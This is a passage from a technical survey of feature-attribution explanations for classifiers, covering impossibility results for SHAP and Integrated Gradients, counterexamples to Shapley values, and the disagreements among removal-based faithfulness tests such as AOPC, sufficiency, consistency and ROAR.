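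The theorem shows what follows when an attribution method satisfies both requirements, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Sarpong and Commey misread it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It covers only the independent rule for filling in unknown features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional rule but leave the proof to others. The theorem does not apply to linear classifiers, where the attributions do reveal the local behaviour. It also requires that a feature can take values close to its actual one, so it applies to exact incomes, ages and pixel values but not to on/off features, such as whether a word is present.

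The guarantees also concern the worst classifier, and attributions may work better on the classifiers that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time for a family of simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they asked whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by moving each feature up and down by a tenth of its range.

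Answers based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, gradients averaged over nearby inputs, and a version of LIME that nudges the raw values sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to chance, but the features were single pixels, so this is weak evidence about lists of image regions.

People use SHAP to predict the effect of a small change, although a fair defence of the formula is that it compares an applicant with the average applicant and was never meant for such predictions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

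Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient answers the question correctly for sufficiently small changes. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) require that a positive attribution mean that slightly raising the feature raises the score. They show that, for smooth classifiers with continuous inputs, any method with this guarantee must agree in sign with the gradient. But if the score changes direction as the feature rises, no single number can be right for changes of every size. In their example, an anomaly detector's score is 1/(1 + e^(−x²)), where x is a measurement's deviation from normal. At x = −0.5 the score is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers the score to 0.50, and raising x further to 1 increases the score to 0.73.

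### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the classifier to answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, one can draw random values from that range, submit each to the classifier, and report an effect if the score changes by more than a set amount. This test never reports an effect that isn't there. If there is a known limit on how steeply the score can change, a sizeable effect must extend over some minimum portion of the range. Each query then has at least some chance p of detecting it, and the chance that n queries all miss it is at most (1 − p)ⁿ.

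The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels where an X-ray might carry a watermark, about 20,000 queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting a specified effect. The method doesn't depend on an attribution formula, but it can test an omitted feature, such as the watermark, only if someone already suspects it.

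Other researchers have avoided the theorem by giving up its assumptions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive. It starts with functions that equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside, for which the right explanation seems clear, and adds up their attributions to explain more complicated classifiers. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal representations and weights of a language model, is neither linear nor complete. Only the differences between its scores matter, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change anything the method computes. The theorem therefore applies to neither approach, but that doesn't show that their attributions are informative.

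### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

The impossibility theorem does not apply to on/off features, but Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found a different problem with them. They compared Shapley values with a definition of relevance taken from logic. A set of features guarantees a decision if holding those features at their current values keeps the decision the same for all values of the other features. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

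*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by the same two researchers, includes a classifier with four yes/no inputs. It returns 1 when x₄ = 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, so only three of the sixteen rows in its truth table give 1: (1, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1). The case to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1), for which the classifier returns 0. Fixing the first three inputs at 1 guarantees this output whatever x₄ is. If any of the three is free to change, the output is no longer guaranteed, because changing that input alone to 0 gives 1. The only minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output is therefore {x₁, x₂, x₃}, and x₄ is irrelevant.

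To compute the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva treat all sixteen rows as equally likely. The inputs are then independent, so it makes no difference whether one uses the independent or the conditional rule. What x₄ adds to the expected score depends on how many of the other three inputs are already known to be 1:

| Others known | Expected score, x₄ unknown | Expected score, x₄ = 1 | Gain from x₄ |
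|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the inputs arrive in random order, each row of this table is equally likely, so the Shapley value of x₄ is the average of the four gains, 11/64 or about 0.17. All four attributions must sum to the score minus the baseline, which is 0 − 3/16. The other three inputs therefore get about −0.12 each, and x₄, the irrelevant feature, has the largest attribution in absolute value.

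The arithmetic is correct, and x₄ does affect the classifier in general, since the output can be 1 only when x₄ = 1. The Shapley value includes that effect because it averages over situations in which the other inputs are unknown. But changing any one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ would reverse this particular decision, while changing x₄ alone would not. Calling the attribution misleading is therefore justified if readers take it as a guide to what would change the decision.

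Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such reversals exist for any number of inputs from four up, but they prove little about how often the reversals occur. Another problem they study is a relevant feature having a Shapley value of zero. They prove that this happens in at least 14 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible classifiers with five inputs. They call this bound loose, and their earlier search through small truth tables found the problems "not at all uncommon". Neither result shows how common the problems are in classifiers trained on real data.

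The same problem occurs in models whose outputs aren't yes/no. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes/no inputs that returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. At (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output. Yet its Shapley value is zero, because learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while learning x₁ after x₂ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. The irrelevant x₂ gets 0.25. The paper also constructs a model with continuous inputs and output that has the same problem.

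### Changing what the Shapley formula shares out

Létoffé and colleagues trace the problem to the quantity being divided, so they keep Shapley's formula and change v(S). Instead of the expected score, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the four-input example, the prediction is guaranteed once x₁, x₂ and x₃ have all been added. Each is the last of the three in a third of the orderings, so each gets 1/3, and x₄ gets 0. In the two-input example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. With this change, a feature's attribution is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

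The repair loses information about size, since a guarantee either holds or doesn't. If the output is a number, the user also has to decide how large a change counts. And because a guarantee must hold for every possible input, a single input that never occurs in practice can break it. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that repaired scores of this kind are at least as hard to compute as the originals.

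For complex classifiers, Létoffé and colleagues therefore check the guarantees only on a sample of inputs. They compared the resulting rankings with those from SHAP on ten tables and one set of handwritten digits, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0 for the digits but 0.84 for a table of iris flowers and well above zero for the other small tables, so their conclusion of "essentially no correlation" is too strong. Low overlap shows that the two methods measure different things, but not which one describes the classifier better.

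The repair could help expose an omitted feature. In the earlier example with a, b and h, fixing a and b doesn't guarantee the score if h is free to vary. Both a and b would then get zero, which would show that the list can't account for the prediction. But if h keeps its value in every altered input, a and b appear to guarantee the score, so their attributions don't reveal the omission.

### Features that only matter together

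A single number per feature may also be the wrong kind of explanation. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that such attributions fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, whereas the impossibility theorem requires a rich class of classifiers.

For example, suppose a spam filter gives a message a score of 1 if it contains both "wire" and "transfer", and 0 otherwise. When both words are present, deleting either or both lowers the score by 1. Attributions of 1 to each word correctly predict the effect of deleting one word, but predict a drop of 2 when both are deleted. The Shapley values, 1/2 for each word, correctly predict the effect of deleting both but not of deleting one. No pair of numbers correctly predicts all three deletions. A single attribution of 1 to the pair does, if the pair counts as removed when either word is missing.

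*Sum-of-Parts* also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of words or pixels, so these can be faithful where attributions to single words or pixels can't. But the groups have to match the way the classifier combines its inputs. The networks in *Sum-of-Parts* learn their groups during training, whereas a segmentation algorithm produces superpixels without using the classifier. The result therefore supports using groups in general, but gives no reason to trust superpixels.

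### Retrained classifiers and other neighbourhoods

Correlated features also make rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear, meaning that one nearly duplicates another, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order). Suppose a and b are collinear, and training the same kind of classifier twice produces one that relies more on a and another, equally accurate, that relies more on b. A faithful ranking must put a first for one classifier and b first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. Declaring a tie between a and b avoids this conflict, and averaging over many trained classifiers partly avoids it. The theorem doesn't rule out faithfully ranking the features of one particular classifier.

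There are also positive results about stability. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives limits on how far attributions can move when the classifier changes slightly. If the scores of two classifiers never differ by more than ε, no feature's Shapley value can differ by more than 2ε. The scores must be this close on all inputs, including unrealistic ones, under the independent rule, but only on realistic inputs under the conditional rule. These limits don't establish faithfulness, because an attribution that hardly moves can still be misleading.

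Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju showed in 2022 why the search for one best attribution method is likely to fail. They treated attribution methods as different ways of approximating the classifier with a simpler function in some neighbourhood of the input. According to Bilodeau and colleagues' summary of the result, the attribution always fails to match the classifier in some neighbourhood, even with SHAP or Integrated Gradients. For example, a straight line fitted to the anomaly detector's scores close to x = −0.5 slopes downwards, a line fitted evenly between −1 and 1 is flat, and one fitted between −0.5 and 2 slopes upwards. Each line describes the detector best in its own neighbourhood. A user can still choose a method for a stated neighbourhood, and for a linear classifier the same line fits everywhere.

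When features are chosen in advance, the list helps determine the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs that switching those features on or off can produce. An explanation that fits the classifier perfectly in that neighbourhood can still fail on another photograph or applicant if a feature missing from the list has a different value.

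## Tests that remove or restore features

In a removal test, the tester removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, or adds them back to an empty input, and records how the classifier's score changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two common tests of this kind because the tester doesn't have to decide beforehand which features ought to matter. If people chose the features by marking the car in a photograph, they would leave out the road, even if the classifier relies on it.

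The tests measure different things because readers can interpret a list of attributions in different ways. Shanklin and colleagues group the tests by the interpretation each one assumes. One group treats attributions as predictions of how much the score will change. Another checks whether the score depends on the top features, and a third checks whether those features are enough to produce the score.

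### What each test measures

Let N be the set of all features that the test can remove, and let v(S) again be the score when only the features in S are present. The score of the unaltered input is f(x). A test needs a rule for replacing removed features, which may differ from the rule used to produce the explanation.

Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), compares predicted and actual changes in the score. The tester subtracts many random changes I from the input and averages

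( Σ φⱼIⱼ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

Suppose every input is 1 and each change sets just one input to 0. The sum is then that input's attribution φⱼ, and the term in square brackets is the drop in the score when that input is set to 0. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so 0 is a perfect score.

Faithfulness correlation, from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), is more lenient. The tester removes many random sets S of the same size and calculates the correlation between

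Σ φⱼ over the features in S, and f(x) − v(N∖S)

where N∖S means every feature except those in S. A perfect value of 1 requires only that the drops rise in proportion to the attributions, so doubling every attribution makes no difference. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. Its photographs each consist of 150,528 colour values, and the test removes 100 random sets of 7,526 values, about 5% of the photograph at a time.

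Comprehensiveness checks whether the score depends on the features that the explanation selects. It comes from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers that point to the passages supporting their outputs. If S is the set of selected words,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − v(N∖S)

and a large value is good, because it means that deleting those words lowers the score a lot.

Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test extends this to a whole ranking. It removes pixels from the most to the least important, plots the probability of the original class after each step, and measures the area under the curve. A small area is good, since it means that the probability fell quickly. If Sₖ is the set of the k highest-ranked features and the test removes d features one by one, the area is

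(1/d) · [ f(x)/2 + v(N∖S₁) + … + v(N∖S_{d−1}) + v(∅)/2 ]

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, averages the drops instead of the remaining scores:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [ f(x) − v(N∖Sₖ) ], for k from 0 to L

where L is the number of steps. A large AOPC is good. It comes from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), which replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values. The same paper also removed the least relevant squares first, in which case the score should stay high for as long as possible, and proposed the gap between the two curves as a further measure.

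Sufficiency checks the opposite of comprehensiveness, by keeping the selected words and deleting the rest:

sufficiency = f(x) − v(S)

A small value is good here, despite the name, because it means the selected words alone nearly reproduce the score. Insertion is the corresponding test for a whole ranking. Petsiuk and colleagues start with a blurred copy of the photograph, restore the pixels from most to least important, and measure the area under the rising curve, which should be large. In the deletion test, they set removed pixels to a constant instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

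Two further tests add random noise to features instead of removing them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average absolute change in the score when noise is added to the top k features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same measure for the remaining features. If an explanation is faithful, PGI should be large and PGU should be small.

### Three explanations of one score

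Shanklin and colleagues use a classifier with four features to prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour different explanations. The case being explained has all four features and scores 20. Dividing every number by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking.

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
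| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| One or none | 0 |

Three explanations give the four features these attributions:

- P: 12, 3, 2, 1
- Q: 2, 4, 3, 1
- R: 2, 1, 4, 3

The top two features are therefore 1 and 2 for P, 2 and 3 for Q, and 3 and 4 for R. Removing P's top two leaves features 3 and 4, which score 6, so P's comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14. Keeping only its top two gives a score of 1, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. The scores in the table also determine the results of the other tests:

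| Test | Better if | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one feature at a time | Low | **0** | 25.5 | 28 |
| Faithfulness correlation, one feature at a time | High | **1** | −0.10 | −0.36 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | High | 14 | 15 | **19** |
| Deletion area | Low | **6** | 8 | 7.25 |
| AOPC, four steps | High | **13.2** | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| Sufficiency, top two | Low | 19 | **13** | 14 |
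| Insertion area | High | 7.5 | **9** | 8.25 |

P is perfect on infidelity because its attributions are exactly the drops from removing each feature alone. It is the worst of the three on sufficiency because features 1 and 2 contribute almost nothing without the others. This also makes R the best on comprehensiveness, since removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2. P does better on deletion area and AOPC because, unlike comprehensiveness, they include the score after a single removal, and removing feature 1, which P ranks first, lowers the score by 12.

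Deletion and insertion rank the three explanations in opposite orders, although both tests here remove features by setting them to 0. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) derive a formula by which the two areas carry the same information when both tests remove features in the same way. But their deletion formula removes the least important features first. The example shows that the equivalence fails when deletion follows the usual order and removes the most important features first.

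### Different claims or poor measurements?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such tests can give different results because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, which is completed differently in each test. They prefer this explanation to two others: that researchers have rival theories of what faithfulness is, and that the tests measure the same thing with different errors. They rewrite eight tests in a common form with three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. All eight use the classifier's scores to assess an explanation, so they share a standard of accuracy. The common form preserves each test's rankings exactly, so the differences lie in what counts as faithful under each test.

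Shanklin and colleagues also have a simpler argument. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. "Features 1 and 2 matter most" is not definite, since it could mean that the score depends on them or that they are enough to determine it. The tester has to choose between these meanings based on what the explanation is for. A developer who wants to delete a misleading cue needs to know which features the score depends on, whereas someone who wants to predict the output from a few facts needs features that are enough to determine it. Shanklin and colleagues' own example is notices that explain loan refusals.

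The shared standard comes partly from their framework, which admits only tests that compare scores. Someone who believes that faithfulness concerns the classifier's internal steps, as Jacovi and Goldberg's phrase "true reasoning process" suggests, could reject all eight. But the argument explains why the tests disagree in the four-feature example, even though nothing there is random or estimated.

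Other researchers have concluded that some of the tests are unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 86% accuracy. They explained its outputs on 10,000 test images with SHAP and three other methods, and added an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network. They scored all five with AOPC, removing up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, and with a faithfulness correlation that removed one pixel at a time. They replaced the removed pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

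They reasoned that a reliable test should rank the methods in much the same order on every image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, for AOPC with average colours, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. With random colours, the corresponding values were 0.22 and 0.13. Alpha for the correlation test never exceeded 0.18.

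The order of removal also mattered. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, SHAP and gradient times input did best. When the least relevant were removed first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector was among the best methods. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low relevance to large patches of even colour. Painting over these patches removes little information, so the score stays high, which counts as success in this test. The edge detector can therefore do well without using any information about the network.

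Low agreement between images is not conclusive by itself, because one method may be better for frogs and another for ships. The effect of the replacement colour is stronger evidence that the tests are unreliable. Two versions of AOPC that removed the same pixels in the same order, but filled them in differently, correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77 across images, depending on the method. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one task, so they present this as proof that the tests can be unreliable, not that they always are.

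Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, studied tabular data instead of images. For five datasets, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network and explained each with three attribution methods, using four reference inputs per method, and with a set of random numbers for comparison. They scored the explanations with PGI, ablation and bottleneck distance. Ablation disturbs features in order of importance and measures how far the classifier's performance falls. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the others, without removing any features, and gives the best score to the set that resembles the others most.

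Their most informative experiment used a logistic regression, for which they could calculate correct attributions. They shuffled a growing share of these among the cases, so that more cases had another case's explanation. A good test should give steadily worse results as this share rises, but only ablation did. Bottleneck distance barely changed until more than half of the explanations were misplaced, and PGI did not fall steadily.

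PGI also depended on k, the number of features disturbed, and users have no theory for choosing it. In a spam dataset with 57 features, one reference input did best when k was 11 or less, another when k was between 12 and 41, and a third when k was higher. With one kind of noise, PGI ranked the random numbers above a real explanation.

Barr and colleagues conclude that there is "little consensus" among the tests, but their results for the neural networks show more agreement. On all five datasets, PGI and ablation gave the same top three explanations in the same order. Bottleneck distance was the outlier, and they acknowledge that it has no built-in notion of faithfulness. It would favour bad explanations if most of the candidates were bad.

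Both accounts of the disagreement are right about different cases. An attribution list can't satisfy P's, Q's and R's favourite tests at once, however carefully one measures, so a tester has to choose which claim to test. But another applicant's explanation is worse whichever claim is chosen, and a test that doesn't score it lower is defective. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, warn that even once the claim is settled, the replacement values, the division into regions and the order of removal can all change the outcome. They treat these tests as one kind of evidence among several. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that the comparison may be unfair if the test removes more information for one explanation than for another.

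Inconsistent terminology makes the results harder to compare. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. A claim that a method is "more faithful" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

### When a removal test reveals an omitted feature

In the earlier example, the classifier is f = a + b + 4h, the case is (1, 1, 1), and the list contains a and b but not h. A sufficiency test can reveal the omission if it keeps a and b and sets everything else to 0. The score then falls from 6 to 2, so the listed features account for only a third of the original score. The tester doesn't need to suspect h, because the test removes everything that isn't on the list.

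If the test can only switch a and b, h stays at 1. Keeping both features leaves the score at 6, a perfect result for sufficiency, and removing both lowers it to 4. The attributions of 1 and 1 predict every change correctly, so infidelity is 0. A classifier that ignored h and always added 4 would produce the same results, so no calculation based on them can detect that the explanation omits h. Sarpong and Commey also list a test that only checks whether the attributions sum to the score minus the baseline. SHAP passes this test by construction, and would pass it here even with h missing.

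When the entry for a also covers h, like the superpixel with the printed code, a test that uses the same entries is even more misleading. Keeping both entries leaves the score at 6 and removing both lowers it to 0, so the list looks both sufficient and comprehensive. Exposing the problem requires a test with smaller units than the explanation uses. Removing a but not h lowers the score by only 1, whereas the explanation gave that entry 5.

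Petsiuk and colleagues tested LIME's superpixel maps by deleting individual pixels. For a photograph of a goldfish, the area under the deletion curve was larger for LIME's map than for their own pixel-level map, which counts as a worse result. However, all the pixels in a superpixel have the same attribution, so the order in which they are deleted is arbitrary. A poor result may mean that LIME's map highlights the wrong region, or only that the right region also contains pixels that don't matter.

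A sufficiency test alone can miss an omitted feature, and so can a comprehensiveness test. Suppose the list contains only a, but a and h are both present. If the classifier gives 6 points when at least one of them is present, keeping only a leaves the score at 6, so the list looks sufficient. Removing a also leaves the score at 6, which shows that something else can produce that score. If the classifier instead gives 6 points only when both are present, removing a lowers the score to 0, so the list looks comprehensive. Keeping only a also lowers it to 0, which shows that a isn't enough by itself. A tester who doesn't know how the features combine should therefore run both tests.

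The test should also keep every listed feature. If it keeps only the five superpixels that LIME displays, the score may fall because the test removed the ninety-five lower-ranked superpixels on the list. The removal itself can also lower the score if the altered input is unlike anything in the training data.

No test of this kind separates a feature from a property of that feature. If the list contains an age band, and the test keeps the band by keeping the applicant's age, it also keeps her exact age. Similarly, a sepia tint survives in every region that the test leaves intact. But a deletion test that replaces regions with black may still show signs of the tint's influence. If the classifier responds to how much of the picture has the tint, removing the top-ranked regions first lowers the score no faster than removing regions at random. Tomsett and colleagues included 100 random orders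 in their study for comparison, which would reveal that the ranking is uninformative but not why.

A good result is weakest as evidence when the test alters inputs in the same way as the explanation method. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing methods minimise infidelity for some choice of random changes, so each gives the best possible explanation according to its own version of the test. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about PGI, whose noisy copies of the input are much like LIME's. Møller and colleagues go further and train a neural network to produce rankings with good insertion and deletion areas. This is reasonable if one accepts those areas as the definition of faithfulness, but a high score from such a method is not independent evidence that its explanations are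 faithful.

Rawal and colleagues propose a check called AXE, which uses only real cases. For each case, it takes the features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the cases in the dataset most similar in those features alone. It then predicts the classifier's output from the outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of predictions that are correct. They tested AXE on classifiers that decide by a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, on real cases but not on artificial inputs, a design meant to mislead LIME or SHAP. In all ten set-ups, AXE gave a better score to explanations that named the protected characteristic than to those that named an innocuous one. PGI failed to do so in three set-ups and PGU in seven. In one lending dataset, AXE gave 1.00 to the correct explanations and 0.68 to the false ones, while PGI gave the false ones a better score.

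A low AXE result can also signal an omission, because features that leave out the real cause should predict the output poorly. But this works only if no listed feature closely tracks the missing cause. Suppose the classifier a + b + 4h accepts every case scoring at least 3, which means every case where h is 1, and the list contains only a and b. If h is unrelated to a and b, they predict acceptance correctly only half the time. If h matches a in 90% of cases, as in the earlier data, they predict it correctly 90% of the time, and the list looks nearly complete.

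### Local fit and consistency

A surrogate's poor local fit can also be a warning sign. Instead of R², *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) uses the share of altered inputs for which the surrogate's output is within a chosen distance of the classifier's, which is easier to interpret. Either measure can reveal h only if h changes among the altered inputs. Suppose the software switches a and b on and off at random and also sets h to 0 or 1 with equal probability for each altered input. Then h causes eight times as much variation in the scores as a and b together, and R² is only about 0.11.

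A poor fit can also occur because the listed features interact or because the score depends on them nonlinearly. To distinguish these causes from an omitted feature, one can submit the same pattern of ones and zeros several times. If the scores differ, something other than the pattern must be influencing them. In LIME's version for tables, this could be where a value falls within its bin.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, proposed a test that needs neither removals nor a surrogate. They call it consistency. If two inputs have the same explanation, they should get the same prediction. For example, if a classifier of landscapes labels one photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra", another photograph with that explanation should also be labelled "savannah". The consistency of an explanation at x is

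the probability that f(x′) = f(x), for a random x′ with the same explanation as x

where f now stands for the predicted class. Averaging this over all inputs gives the consistency of the whole method. To estimate it from a sample, one takes each case in turn, finds the other cases with the same explanation, and calculates the share that has the same prediction. A case whose explanation is unique counts as 0.

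This test can catch an omission that removal tests on the listed features miss. With h held at its actual value, the cases (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) both have attributions of 1 and 1. Their scores are 6 and 2, so with a threshold of 3 the classifier accepts one and rejects the other. If h is unrelated to a and b, overall consistency is 0.5, which is chance level. If h matches a 90% of the time, consistency rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, because conflicting pairs are rarer.

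Dasgupta and colleagues state that LIME can fail the test, since inputs with the same interpretable representation get the same surrogate even if their labels differ. They also prove that SHAP always passes, because its attributions add up to the score minus a constant baseline, so two cases with the same attributions must have the same score. The proof assumes that this sum is correct and that every case has the same baseline. Either assumption can fail when a feature is missing from the list. If h is held fixed, the two cases have different baselines. If h is drawn from the data, the attributions don't add up to the actual score minus the baseline.

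The consistency test detects influence that is missing from the attributions but not influence assigned to the wrong feature, so passing it doesn't prove that the list is complete. When the entry for a also covers h, the attributions are 5 and 1 for (1, 1, 1), but 1 and 1 for (1, 1, 0). Because the explanations differ, the test finds no conflict, even though a is still credited with h's influence. The test also finds no conflict when the software hides the gap in the sum by dividing it between a and b.

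Measuring consistency also requires the same explanation to appear for more than one input. In an experiment on film reviews, Dasgupta and colleagues explained a linear classifier by highlighting the word with the largest coefficient, which scored 0.69 for consistency. Always highlighting the first word scored 0.37. Highlighting every word has a true consistency of 1 but scored 0, because no two reviews were the same and so no explanation appeared twice. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no test on a finite sample can establish consistency when every explanation is unique.

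Numerical attributions are nearly always unique. On six tabular datasets, the estimated consistency of exact SHAP values was 0.03 or less. Rounding them raised the estimate to 0.95 for census data, but even the coarsest rounding left it at 0 for a chess dataset, where keeping only the signs of the attributions gave 0.33. Rounding also treats slightly different explanations as the same, so when two cases have matching explanations but opposite predictions, the cause may be the rounding rather than an omission. A tester can find out which by comparing the two raw inputs, because whatever separates the predictions must be among their differences.

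## Whether removing features distorts the test

A removal test can mislead because it creates inputs unlike those the classifier was trained on, such as a photograph with black patches or a sentence with missing words. The score may fall because of this damage, even if the classifier didn't rely on the removed features. The replacement can also keep the score high. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white cats. If the tester removes parts of a black cat by painting them black, the score for "black cat" may stay the same or rise.

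Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, show how much damage removing pixels can do. They set between 5% and 50% of each image's pixels to zero, using three datasets and three neural networks, and measured the average loss of accuracy on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the loss when every pixel is removed). Removing pixels in random order gave a loss of 0.76. Grad-CAM, an attribution method that highlights broad regions, also gave 0.76 when its most important pixels were removed first, so on this measure it looks no better than chance. But when its least important pixels were removed first, the networks kept 79% of the accuracy they would lose if every pixel were removed, compared with 23% for a random order.

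Grad-CAM's ranking was therefore informative, but the damage to the images had hidden this. A likely reason is that scattered black pixels spoil the texture of the whole picture, while one black region leaves the rest intact. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) had already attributed the fall in such tests to both the isolation of pixels and the loss of information.

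Text has the same problem. *ICE* (2026) tested two attribution methods on seven language models and found that faithfulness estimates differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on how the tester removed words. Deleting words usually inflated the estimates on short texts, but the pattern reversed on long ones.

Researchers still use masked inputs both to rank explanations and to produce them. For example, in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) mask image regions and record the score to find a small set of regions that supports the output. If the classifier reacts oddly to masks, such a search may select regions partly because of that reaction.

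The shape of the mask can carry information too. If an explanation marks a bird exactly and the tester paints it grey, the outline of the masked area may be enough to identify the bird. Superpixels are prone to this because their borders tend to follow the edges of objects. The position of the masked area can also reveal the class, as the position of the selected words does in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. A method called ROAD makes the masked area harder to see by filling it with colours interpolated from neighbouring pixels, plus some noise, but the interpolated colours may preserve part of what the tester meant to remove.

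### Retraining the classifier

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester uses an attribution method to rank the pixels in every image of a dataset, removes the highest-ranked ones, and trains a new classifier on the altered images. These images are not off-distribution for the new classifier, so a large fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels were informative. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

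Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute this result to the test. ROAR assumes that the images contain almost nothing useful once the most important features are gone. This is false if the original classifier ignored some informative features, because the new one can learn to use them. It can also be false because pixels with negative attributions rank last, so they stay in the image even if they show part of the object. Cai and colleagues call this the "Sign issue".

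Part of an object can get a negative attribution because the probabilities of all the classes must sum to 1. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "kite" (the bird of prey) and "eagle", and gives a photograph of a kite raw scores of 3 for "kite" and 1 for "eagle". The probability of "kite" is then 1/(1 + e^(1 − 3)), or 0.88. Suppose the wings contribute 1 point to "kite" and 2 to "eagle". Without the wings, the raw scores would be 2 and −1, and the probability of "kite" would rise to 0.95. The wings therefore get a negative attribution, although they raise the raw score for "kite". In a dataset with many other classes, a classifier retrained on images that still show the wings can use them to rule out everything except birds.

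Cai and colleagues therefore reverse the procedure. The tester keeps the highest-ranked pixels, removes the rest and retrains, so high accuracy now counts in the explanation's favour. In their fastest version, the tester starts from the explained classifier and retrains only its final layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds. A companion test removes the pixels with the largest attributions, whether positive or negative, and again retrains only the final layer. The overall score is the area between the two accuracy curves.

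They compared three gradient methods on three small image datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, all three methods scored below random on ROAR, and Integrated Gradients came first on one dataset and last on another. On the tests that keep the top pixels, Integrated Gradients came first every time. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Integrated Gradients had an overall score of 21.5 for the ResNet-50 network but only 3.3 for Swin-T, which has a different design. A version that averages Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the image scored about 30 on both networks.

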